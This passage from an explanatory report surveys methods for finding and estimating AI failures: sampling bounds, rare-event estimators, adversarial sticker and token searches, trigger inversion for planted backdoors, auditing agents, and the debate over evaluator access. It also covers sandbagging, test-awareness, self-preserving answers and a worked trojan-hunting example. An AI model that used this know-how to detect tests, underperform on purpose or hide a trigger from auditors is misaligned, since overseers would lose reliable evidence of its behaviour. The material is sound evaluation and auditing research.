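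This check matters even with full access to the model. For the same model, the estimated success rate of the RP₂ sticker fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent when calculated over a whole approach instead of separate frames. A developer who looked only at per-frame rates would have overestimated the danger from hidden signs and underestimated the danger from false ones. Per-frame rates can also exaggerate the difference between two attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues examined a design that raised the per-frame success rate of false signs by 22 percentage points but raised the estimate over a whole approach only from 98.2 to 100 percent.

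A model failure that the product currently blocks is still worth recording, because the product can change while the model stays the same. For example, a carmaker worried about false signs might make its cars discard detections sooner, which would make stickers that hide real signs from the model more likely to work.

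## What a search that finds nothing shows

When a search turns up no failures, the developer still doesn't know whether a failing input exists or how often the system will fail in use. These are separate questions, and the tools described so far mostly address the first.

An optimized search can prove that failing inputs exist by finding one, but it can't rule them out, because it may get stuck or look in the wrong place. For example, PGD missed many of the failures that random squares found in the hardened digit classifier.

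Even a successful search doesn't show how often users will encounter the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that optimization can find behaviors too rare to come up in practice. For example, a specific string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would turn up about once in 10^94 random 20-token strings. But that figure no longer applies once somebody posts the string online and others paste it into their prompts. How often a failure occurs depends on who uses the system and how, as well as on the model.

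### The sampling bound

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw inputs at random from those the system will receive and count the failures. If each input has probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance that *n* independent inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

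If 10,000 random inputs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A service with 10 million uses a day could stay within that limit and still fail 3,000 times a day.

| Random inputs with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 10 million uses |
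|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million test inputs with no failures, which is three days of the service's traffic. The table also assumes the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80 percent, every limit rises by a quarter.

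The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model could pass any number of tests drawn from this year's conversations, but the resulting bound would not apply to conversations in 2032. The same problem arises if the model has a planted trigger, or if an attacker writes prompts that ordinary users don't.

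### Estimating very low probabilities

Hilton's team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, has looked for ways to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling to measure. They used a simple kind of event, in which a language model picks one particular token as its most likely next token. For a model *M*, a target token *t* and inputs *x* from a distribution *D*, the quantity to estimate is

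*q* = P( *M*(*x*) = *t* ), with *x* drawn from *D*

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same problem for *q* between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution, *r*, that favors the event, and corrects for this by counting each input that causes the event as *D*(*x*)/*r*(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose only one input causes the event. Its probability under *D* is one in a million, and a search has found an *r* that draws it a tenth of the time. Each hit then counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. In 1,000 draws the tester gets about 100 hits, which add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability, one in a million.

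The method has to find inputs that cause the event, and for the rarest tokens it often finds none. Its estimate is then exactly zero, which only means that the search found nothing. The method also requires the exact probability of every input under *D*. Hilton's team could calculate this because they used artificial inputs whose tokens they drew independently, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a particular prompt.

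A second method, quadratic logit decomposition, works with activations instead of text. The tester runs *n* ordinary inputs through the model and splits each one's final activations into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. Combining every token-favoring part with every remainder gives *n*² artificial activations, so 1,000 inputs yield a million. The tester then counts how many of these would produce the token.

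This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The method first rescales the activations to remove correlations, but uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. If *u* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and *v* = *u*², their correlation is zero, but mixing their values freely would produce the pair *u* = 1, *v* = 0, which never occurs. Parulekar and Liu found that this method mainly errs by overestimating rare events.

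Their own method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the token and copies the rest. It then changes the copies slightly at random, keeping them close to typical activations, and repeats. If a tenth of the population survives each of six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method's weak point is that it defines "typical" by fitting a simplified distribution to the activations, so any error in that distribution affects the estimate.

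Which method comes out ahead depends on how the evaluation scores errors. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, Hilton's team used the loss

*q*/*p* − log(*q*/*p*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Earlier evaluations avoided infinite scores by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu use a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized roughly equally, their method beat quadratic logit decomposition on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it errs on the high side, so an auditor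 worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

All these tests used very small models and a single output token, so they are far from estimating how often a deployed model would help with fraud. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies properties of whole texts, such as unusually high scores on a readability formula, but it also uses a small model, one that writes children's stories.

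Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising than using black-box methods. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. But that result is an average over networks with random weights, and a trained network's weights aren't random. Estimating an average output is also much easier than estimating the probability of a rare one.

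### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues take a different approach, which works on full-sized models. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior, then extrapolate from the highest values. Two sets of 1,000 queries might both produce no failures and so have the same sampling bound. But if one set contains queries with a 5 percent chance of failure and the other contains none above one in a million, the first is much more worrying.

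The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. If ψ(*n*) is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, then

log(1/*n*) = *a*·ψ(*n*) + *b*

The team fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line to larger values of *n*. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction, which is two thirds in the example below.

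| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A failure can become likely over many queries even if each query carries little risk. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

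For the main test, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were two Claude models from 2024 and their base models (versions without the later training that makes them assistants). To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which they could calculate without having the model generate any text.

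The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method.

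The difference was larger when the team forecast how many queries would exceed an elicitation probability, such as 50 percent, that almost none in the test set exceeded. The main method was typically off by a factor of 6 or 7. The bell curve was typically off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, because it was fitted mostly to harmless queries and so predicted the few dangerous ones poorly.

The probability of an exact sentence is a poor measure of harmful help because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword specific to the substance. The average error fell to 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent. This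 test is more realistic, but it requires at least a million responses for each substance, and a keyword doesn't prove that a response is useful to an attacker.

The team also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer had an average absolute error of 0.05. The error was 0.14 on the questions a developer would most want to forecast, those where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not.

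These forecasts share the sampling bound's main weakness, because the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behavior. For each substance, every query came from one instruction to one model, so the forecast can't account for a new style of attack. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extending the line to a million times as many queries.

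Making the behavior more common can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that mixes a target model's logits with those of a second model, measures how often the behavior occurs in the mixtures and extrapolates to the target alone. The method estimated the rates of rare harmful behaviors in Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a thirtieth of the responses that plain sampling needs. One reader objected that the second model may show only one form of the behavior. If the second model insults people by calling them "numbskull", the mixtures will produce that word more often but not "buffoon", so the extrapolation would miss most of the insults from a target that prefers "buffoon".

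### Transluce's propensity bound

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains investigator models to write realistic prompts that elicit a described behavior. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) explains that this training is difficult for rare behaviors because nearly every reward is zero. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, a lower bound on how strongly a model tends toward a behavior.

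The bound uses a proposal model, a second model that produces the behavior more readily than the target does. Let *s*(*y*) be a score between 0 and 1 for how well response *y* shows the behavior, *p*(*y*) the target's probability of writing *y* in reply to a given prompt, and *r*(*y*) the proposal model's probability. A bound of this kind has the form

log E_*p*[ *s*(*y*) ] ≥ E_*r*[ log *s*(*y*) + log *p*(*y*) − log *r*(*y*) ]

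The left side is the logarithm of the target's average score. The right side needs only responses from the proposal model and the target's probability of writing each one. The step between them uses Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same step for a different purpose.

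Suppose only two responses show the behavior, and the target writes them with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003, so the true rate is 0.004. A proposal model that writes each half the time gives a bound of √(0.002 × 0.006), or about 0.0035. One that writes only the first response gives 0.001. One that writes the first a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time, the same proportions as in the target, gives exactly 0.004. The gap between the bound and the true rate therefore depends on how closely the proposal model matches the target's proportions among responses that show the behavior, and a tester who sees only the bound can't tell how large the gap is.

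Even a loose bound can guide training, because it rises when a prompt makes the behavior more likely. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a careers page that profiles Transluce, reports that the lab used the bound on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The investigators found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

A high propensity bound shows that a behavior occurs at least that often for the prompts tested. A low bound doesn't show that the behavior is rare, because the proposal model may be a poor match. The sampling bound puts an upper limit on how common a failure can be, but doesn't show that it ever happens. Schwettmann also points out that the investigators' prompts don't show how likely such situations are in real use. To find out, Transluce suggests measuring behavior on real user data where it is available, and is building simulated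 users for comparing models.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have tried to measure how thorough a set of tests is, instead of how often the system fails. Software engineers do this with code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. If the tests never run a line, they can't reveal a mistake in it. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a version for neural networks:

neuron coverage = (units that at least one test input activates above a threshold) / (all units)

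If 700 of a network's 1,000 units exceed the activation threshold on at least one test image, coverage is 70 percent. DeepXplore changes existing images by following the gradient of an objective that rewards both activating new units and making several networks trained for the same task disagree. It needs no separate judge to detect an error, because when the networks give different labels, at least one must be wrong. Retraining on the resulting images improved the networks' accuracy by up to 3 percent.

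DeepXplore's images achieved 34.4 percent higher coverage than the same number of random images and 33.2 percent higher coverage than adversarial ones. The adversarial images, which were built to cause errors, therefore covered only about 1 percent more than the random ones. On this evidence, a coverage score barely distinguishes a set of inputs that break a network from a set that doesn't.

This makes sense because a unit in a network responds to many things, unlike a line of code, which a programmer writes for a particular case, and a mistake usually depends on a combination of units. Photographs of cows in pastures might activate every unit in a network without showing that it relies on the grass. A handful of images could be enough for full coverage, even though 1,000 units that can each be above or below the threshold have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

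Later researchers proposed finer measures of coverage, including some that count activations near or beyond the limits of a unit's normal range. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) concludes from this work that high coverage can't show that a testing method is effective, and cites earlier doubts about whether raising coverage is a meaningful goal. High coverage gives a developer little reason to think that an unsuccessful search was thorough, though low coverage may still be a sign that a test set is narrow.

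### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that a search found nothing because there was nothing to find. A verifier takes a network, a search space *S* and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in *S*. For an image classifier, *S* might be all versions of a particular photograph with each pixel changed by at most ε, and the property might be that the label stays the same. A RobustBench score counts the images that its four attacks failed to break, so a better attack could lower it. If a verifier proves that 70 percent of the images are safe, no attack within the same limits can bring accuracy below 70 percent.

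A simple verifier tracks ranges instead of single numbers. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. That one calculation covers infinitely many inputs and proves the difference is always positive. The verifier carries such ranges through each layer and checks whether the correct logit's lowest possible value is above every other logit's highest.

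The ranges a verifier calculates for each unit tend to become wider than the values the unit can actually take. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Their difference is always 0, but calculating it from the ranges alone gives anything between −0.4 and 0.4. After several layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything, even if the network is safe. Verifiers can narrow them by splitting the problem into cases, such as whether a unit is active, but 50 undecided units could require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. A verifier may therefore prove the property, find an input that violates it, or run out of time.

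*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual comparison of tools, in which eight teams ran verifiers on hardware of equal cost across 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Verifiers mostly handle networks with thousands to a few million weights. They can handle larger ones only when the property being checked is narrow, such as one that allows only very small changes to the input. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind AuditBench, is far above the usual range, with 70 billion weights.

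Besides their size, language models are hard to verify because a verifier needs the property as an exact mathematical statement. That is possible for "the label stays the same" but not for "the reply never encourages self-harm". A tester could use a judge model's verdict instead, but the proof would then have to cover the judge as well, and would guarantee only that the judge never flags a reply. For an image classifier, a proof about small pixel changes to a photograph of a cow in a pasture doesn't rule out a mistake on a photograph of a cow at the beach, because the beach photograph lies outside *S*.

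## The tools compared by access and by the failures they reach

Each family of tools misses different failures and requires something that a tester may not have. For example, a verifier that checks small pixel changes will never test an image of a cow on a beach, but a text-to-image search could generate one within minutes.

| Tool | Access needed | Other assumptions | Failures reached | Failures missed | Best evidence of transfer |
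|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel and patch search | White-box, or black-box with more queries | Sample images; a target class for targeted attacks | Faint changes to every pixel, stickers | Natural objects, whole-image styles | Stickers hid signs from one of four commercial cars |
| Trigger inversion | White-box for images; token probabilities or the model's files for text | Clean images or prompts; a trigger or output with a fixed form | Planted stickers, mild tints and warps, repeated phrases | Most flaws that nobody planted, strong styles, triggers defined by topic | Not needed, because the search runs on the suspect model |
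| Feature visualization | White-box | A unit or class to visualize | Features that excite a class, including some planted triggers | Failures that depend on the starting picture | Weak: photographs helped people predict a network's responses better |
| Generator-based features | White-box, or several surrogates | Image generator, target class; a clean reference model helps | Patches that people can describe | Whole-image styles, shapes the generator can't draw | Ten printed patches kept over half of their effect on average |
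| Natural-image search | White-box; a weaker version needs only answers | Pool of photographs, target class or object, usually an image generator | Real objects in odd combinations, photographs that cause hallucinations | Objects missing from the pool, whole-image styles | DASH's failures are already real photographs |
| Scene generation | Black-box; a white-box surrogate for steering | 3D models or a text-to-image generator; a judge of what each picture shows | Unusual poses, surfaces and settings | Faint pixel patterns, things the generator draws badly | Results on real photographs matched the renderings 85% of the time |
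| Token search | White-box, or a surrogate | A target output or a score; a reliable judge | Odd strings that produce a chosen output | Most failures that need fluent prompts or a conversation | Mixed: suffixes worked on some other models and not on others |
| Investigator models | Black-box with probabilities | A description of the behavior; a reliable judge | Fluent single prompts | Behaviors nobody described, failures that take several turns | Weak: most tests used the model that the investigator trained against |
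| Auditing agents | Black-box; more is optional | A capable agent, a reliable judge | Tendencies that emerge over a conversation | Behaviors the agent never thinks to test | Mixed: real code left cheating rates unchanged in one study and lowered scores in another |

### Where the tools overlap and where they run out

Testers have the most choice when the failure comes from a visible object in one part of an image. Patch search, trigger inversion and generator-based features can all find a sticker. Natural-image search and scene generation can both find a real object in an unexpected place. For language models, investigators and auditing agents both produce fluent prompts that a user might type.

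For other failures, testers depend on a single family of tools. Only pixel search looks for faint perturbations, and only auditing agents routinely follow a tendency through a long conversation. Gibberish prompts come mainly from token search, because a model that writes fluent text almost never produces them. Where only one family applies, it helps to vary the search method, for example by trying random square-shaped changes as well as following gradients.

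None of the tools works reliably for some failures. In the image benchmark, people could not recognize the style triggers from any tool's pictures. Text triggers that consist of a topic or a writing style pose a similar problem because there is no fixed string to recover. Even with extra tools, auditing agents made almost no progress on models that had learned a behavior from conversations and had been strongly trained against confessing it.

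The difficulty of finding style triggers may reflect a lack of suitable tools more than a hard limit. A tester could use style-transfer software to repaint a few photographs in each of a collection of textures, then check whether any texture makes the network's predictions converge on one class. This is natural-image search with repainting instead of pasting, and it needs only the predicted labels. None of the nine tools in the benchmark did this, so its success rate is unknown. It would fail if the collection contained nothing close to the trigger.

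### Combining search spaces

A tool can find only the failure-causing inputs in its search space, no matter how long it searches. A penalty can also cause it to miss failures within that space. For example, a tool that penalizes disfluent prompts will rarely return gibberish, even if its search space includes it.

Suppose two tools each find half of a network's flaws. If their successes are independent, together they find

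1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 75 percent

A second tool adds nothing if it finds only the flaws the first tool found, so it is most useful when it searches a different space. This is partly why Casper, Li and colleagues recommend combining tools.

But more tools produce more false leads. If five tools each raise a false alarm on one class in ten, the tester of a 20-class network has ten false leads to check. Extra tools can also be a distraction, as Petri's summaries were for AuditBench's agent. It is probably better to run the tools separately and test each result as a hypothesis, one at a time.

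Tools can also work in sequence. SNAFUE and DASH use synthetic pictures to decide which real photographs to try. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe hybrid attacks, in which one search starts from another's result. For instance, a tester could use gradients to improve a fluent prompt that almost works.

### The argument over white-box access

Several tools in the table need the model's internals or a good surrogate, and some of the others work better with them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues therefore argue that outside auditors should get white-box access, along with training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. One of their reasons is that many black-box attacks are slower ways to get a gradient that an auditor with the weights could compute directly.

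White-box access also allows tests that have no black-box equivalent. In a latent-space attack, the tester searches for a change to the activations that causes a failure, without first finding an input that would produce that change. This suits language models because activations, unlike tokens, can change gradually. If no change within some range causes the failure, no input whose activations stay within that range can cause it either. However, a harmful change may not correspond to any real input. As with pixels, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists.

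An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check whether a little extra training restores a capability the developer tried to remove. An auditor who can separate the model from its filters can tell whether the model or the filters blocked a request.

Their most ambitious claim is that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. They imagine an auditor who suspects that a language model tailors its answers to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against such tailoring than any number of balanced replies. The logic is sound, but a capable model almost certainly represents what users say about themselves. The test would then be inconclusive, because a model can represent a user's politics without changing its answers.

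*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access works on any model and shows how the actual system behaves. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. AuditBench's results seem to support black-box access more strongly, because the three best tools it tested were all black-box and no white-box tool came close to them overall.

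These positions conflict less than they seem. AuditBench ranked tools, and an auditor with the weights can use every tool on the list, including the black-box ones. Sheshadri and colleagues showed that certain white-box tools, which read or steered activations, added little for one small agent. The benchmark didn't test gradient-based prompt search, fine-tuning or access to training data, which are a large part of what Casper, Ezell and colleagues want auditors to have. Casper, Ezell and colleagues had also conceded that some black-box attacks compete well with white-box ones on language models.

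AuditBench also uses "black-box" broadly. Its best tools relied on text completion, user sampling and prefilling, none of which an ordinary chat window offers. The result therefore supports giving auditors flexible query access as well as access to the model's internals.

Still, AuditBench gives reason to doubt that white-box access is enough. The white-box tools did worse than the black-box tools even though the planted behaviors came from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues note may leave unusually readable traces in a model's activations. But the same paper also cites a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests).

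A model that recognizes a test poses a similar problem, because its replies no longer show how it behaves in practice. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for such behavior, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access partly to detect this awareness when the model doesn't mention it in its written reasoning. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but its argument holds because more queries can't fix a test if the model changes its behavior whenever it notices one.

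An auditor who has time to add only one tool for a language model today should probably choose a scaffolded black-box one. But this is a poor reason to withhold the weights, because different failures call for different tools and nobody knows in advance which failures the model has.

The risk of leaks is a better reason for caution about white-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box methods remotely without copying the weights, or work at the developer's offices. They also describe letting auditors develop tests on a mock model and dataset, then submit them to run on the real ones. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes special hardware and a controlled channel that would release analytical results but not the raw parameters. A useful channel is hard to design because some combinations of activations and weights would let an auditor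 reconstruct parts of the model.

### What outside evaluators get in 2026

In 2025, outside testers usually worked through an API, a programming interface for sending requests to a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), no outside tester had deeper access than this to GPT-5, or had access for more than three weeks at a stretch. The access included versions with the safety filters off and versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* adds that several organizations could read models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

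Outside access to AI models widened in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* lists US government testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

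The newest arrangement is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends making these assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access".

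OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- **METR** can sample from checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training. It can also examine records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own searches within that run.
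- **Apollo Research** gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring records. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work there for four months.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will analyze model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- **Transluce** gets a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and many past transcripts.

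*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six weeks of access, starting in early December, as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI declined and how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

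Critics told NPR that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the program.

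For the tools in the table, most of these arrangements widen access more than they deepen it. Sampling from an unreleased checkpoint lets outsiders test a model they would otherwise never see, but it is still black-box testing. Training data and monitoring records are side information. Goodfire is the clearest case of an outside organization working with a model's internals, and its main audience is the developer. Most outside evaluators would therefore still need surrogate models for gradient-based searches, while methods that need only queries or records have become much more practical.

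### One classifier, two testers

Suppose a company sells a network that sorts photographs into 20 kinds of farm animal. An outside auditor can send the network 50,000 pictures and see only the predicted labels. The developer has the weights and the 100,000 training photographs, 5,000 for each animal. Neither knows that the network relies on grass to recognize cows, or that somebody has planted a trojan that makes the network label any animal with a blue ear tag a "goat".

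The auditor should skip targeted pixel search, which could take millions of label-only queries for one image, and start with scene generation, which needs only labels. Testing 20 animals in 25 settings, with 20 pictures of each combination, takes 10,000 queries. If the model does badly on cows on beaches, the auditor should check that the failing pictures really show cows and then repeat the test with real photographs. Testing the 20 worst combinations on 100 photographs each takes another 2,000 queries.

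Next, the auditor can run a natural-image search on a public animal classifier and try the results on the product. Pairing each animal with the five it most resembles gives 100 pairs. Testing ten objects per pair, each pasted into 15 photographs, takes 15,000 queries. Some of the objects may also work on the product, but the ear tag almost certainly won't be among them. The public classifier never saw the poisoned photographs, so a search on it wouldn't favor blue tags. Surrogates can help find flaws that two networks share, but a planted trigger usually affects only one.

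Repainting 20 photographs, one for each animal, in 500 textures takes 10,000 more queries. If the classifier labels nearly every animal in one texture a sheep, the auditor can run the same pictures through the public classifier. If that classifier also labels them sheep, the texture probably just looks like wool. The total so far is 37,000 queries, which leaves 13,000 for ordinary photographs and repeats. The auditor's report should state that these tests give almost no evidence about planted stickers.

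The developer can start by counting the cow photographs without grass in the training data. A low count would suggest the bias before any search begins, and testing the network on the auditor's beach pictures would show whether it depends on grass.

To look for a trojan, the developer can run trigger inversion once for each of the 20 classes. If "goat" needs an unusually small pattern, the developer can check the training data for the reason. Suppose that the attacker poisoned 1 in 3,000 photographs, or about 33, and that 2 percent of all labels are wrong by accident. A review of every mislabeled photograph would cover about 2,033, and fewer than 2 percent of them would show the tag. Only about 133 of the mislabeled photographs would be labeled "goat", and a quarter of those would show the tag. Even if the reconstructed pattern were only a bluish smudge, the developer would know to check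 the photographs labeled "goat".

After removing those 33 photographs, the developer can retrain the network and check that real ear tags no longer change its answers. Generator-based features and natural-image search are also worth trying, starting with the 100 most similar pairs. Pixel search is worth trying too, with both gradients and random squares in case the gradients are misleading.

The developer's other advantage is unlimited queries. A style trigger that affects only horses would change the label of just one of the auditor's 20 photographs per texture, which would look like an ordinary mistake. With 200,000 runs of the network, the developer can test 20 photographs of every animal in all 500 textures and see whether the horses consistently get the same wrong label. This test would still miss the trigger if none of the 500 textures resembled it.
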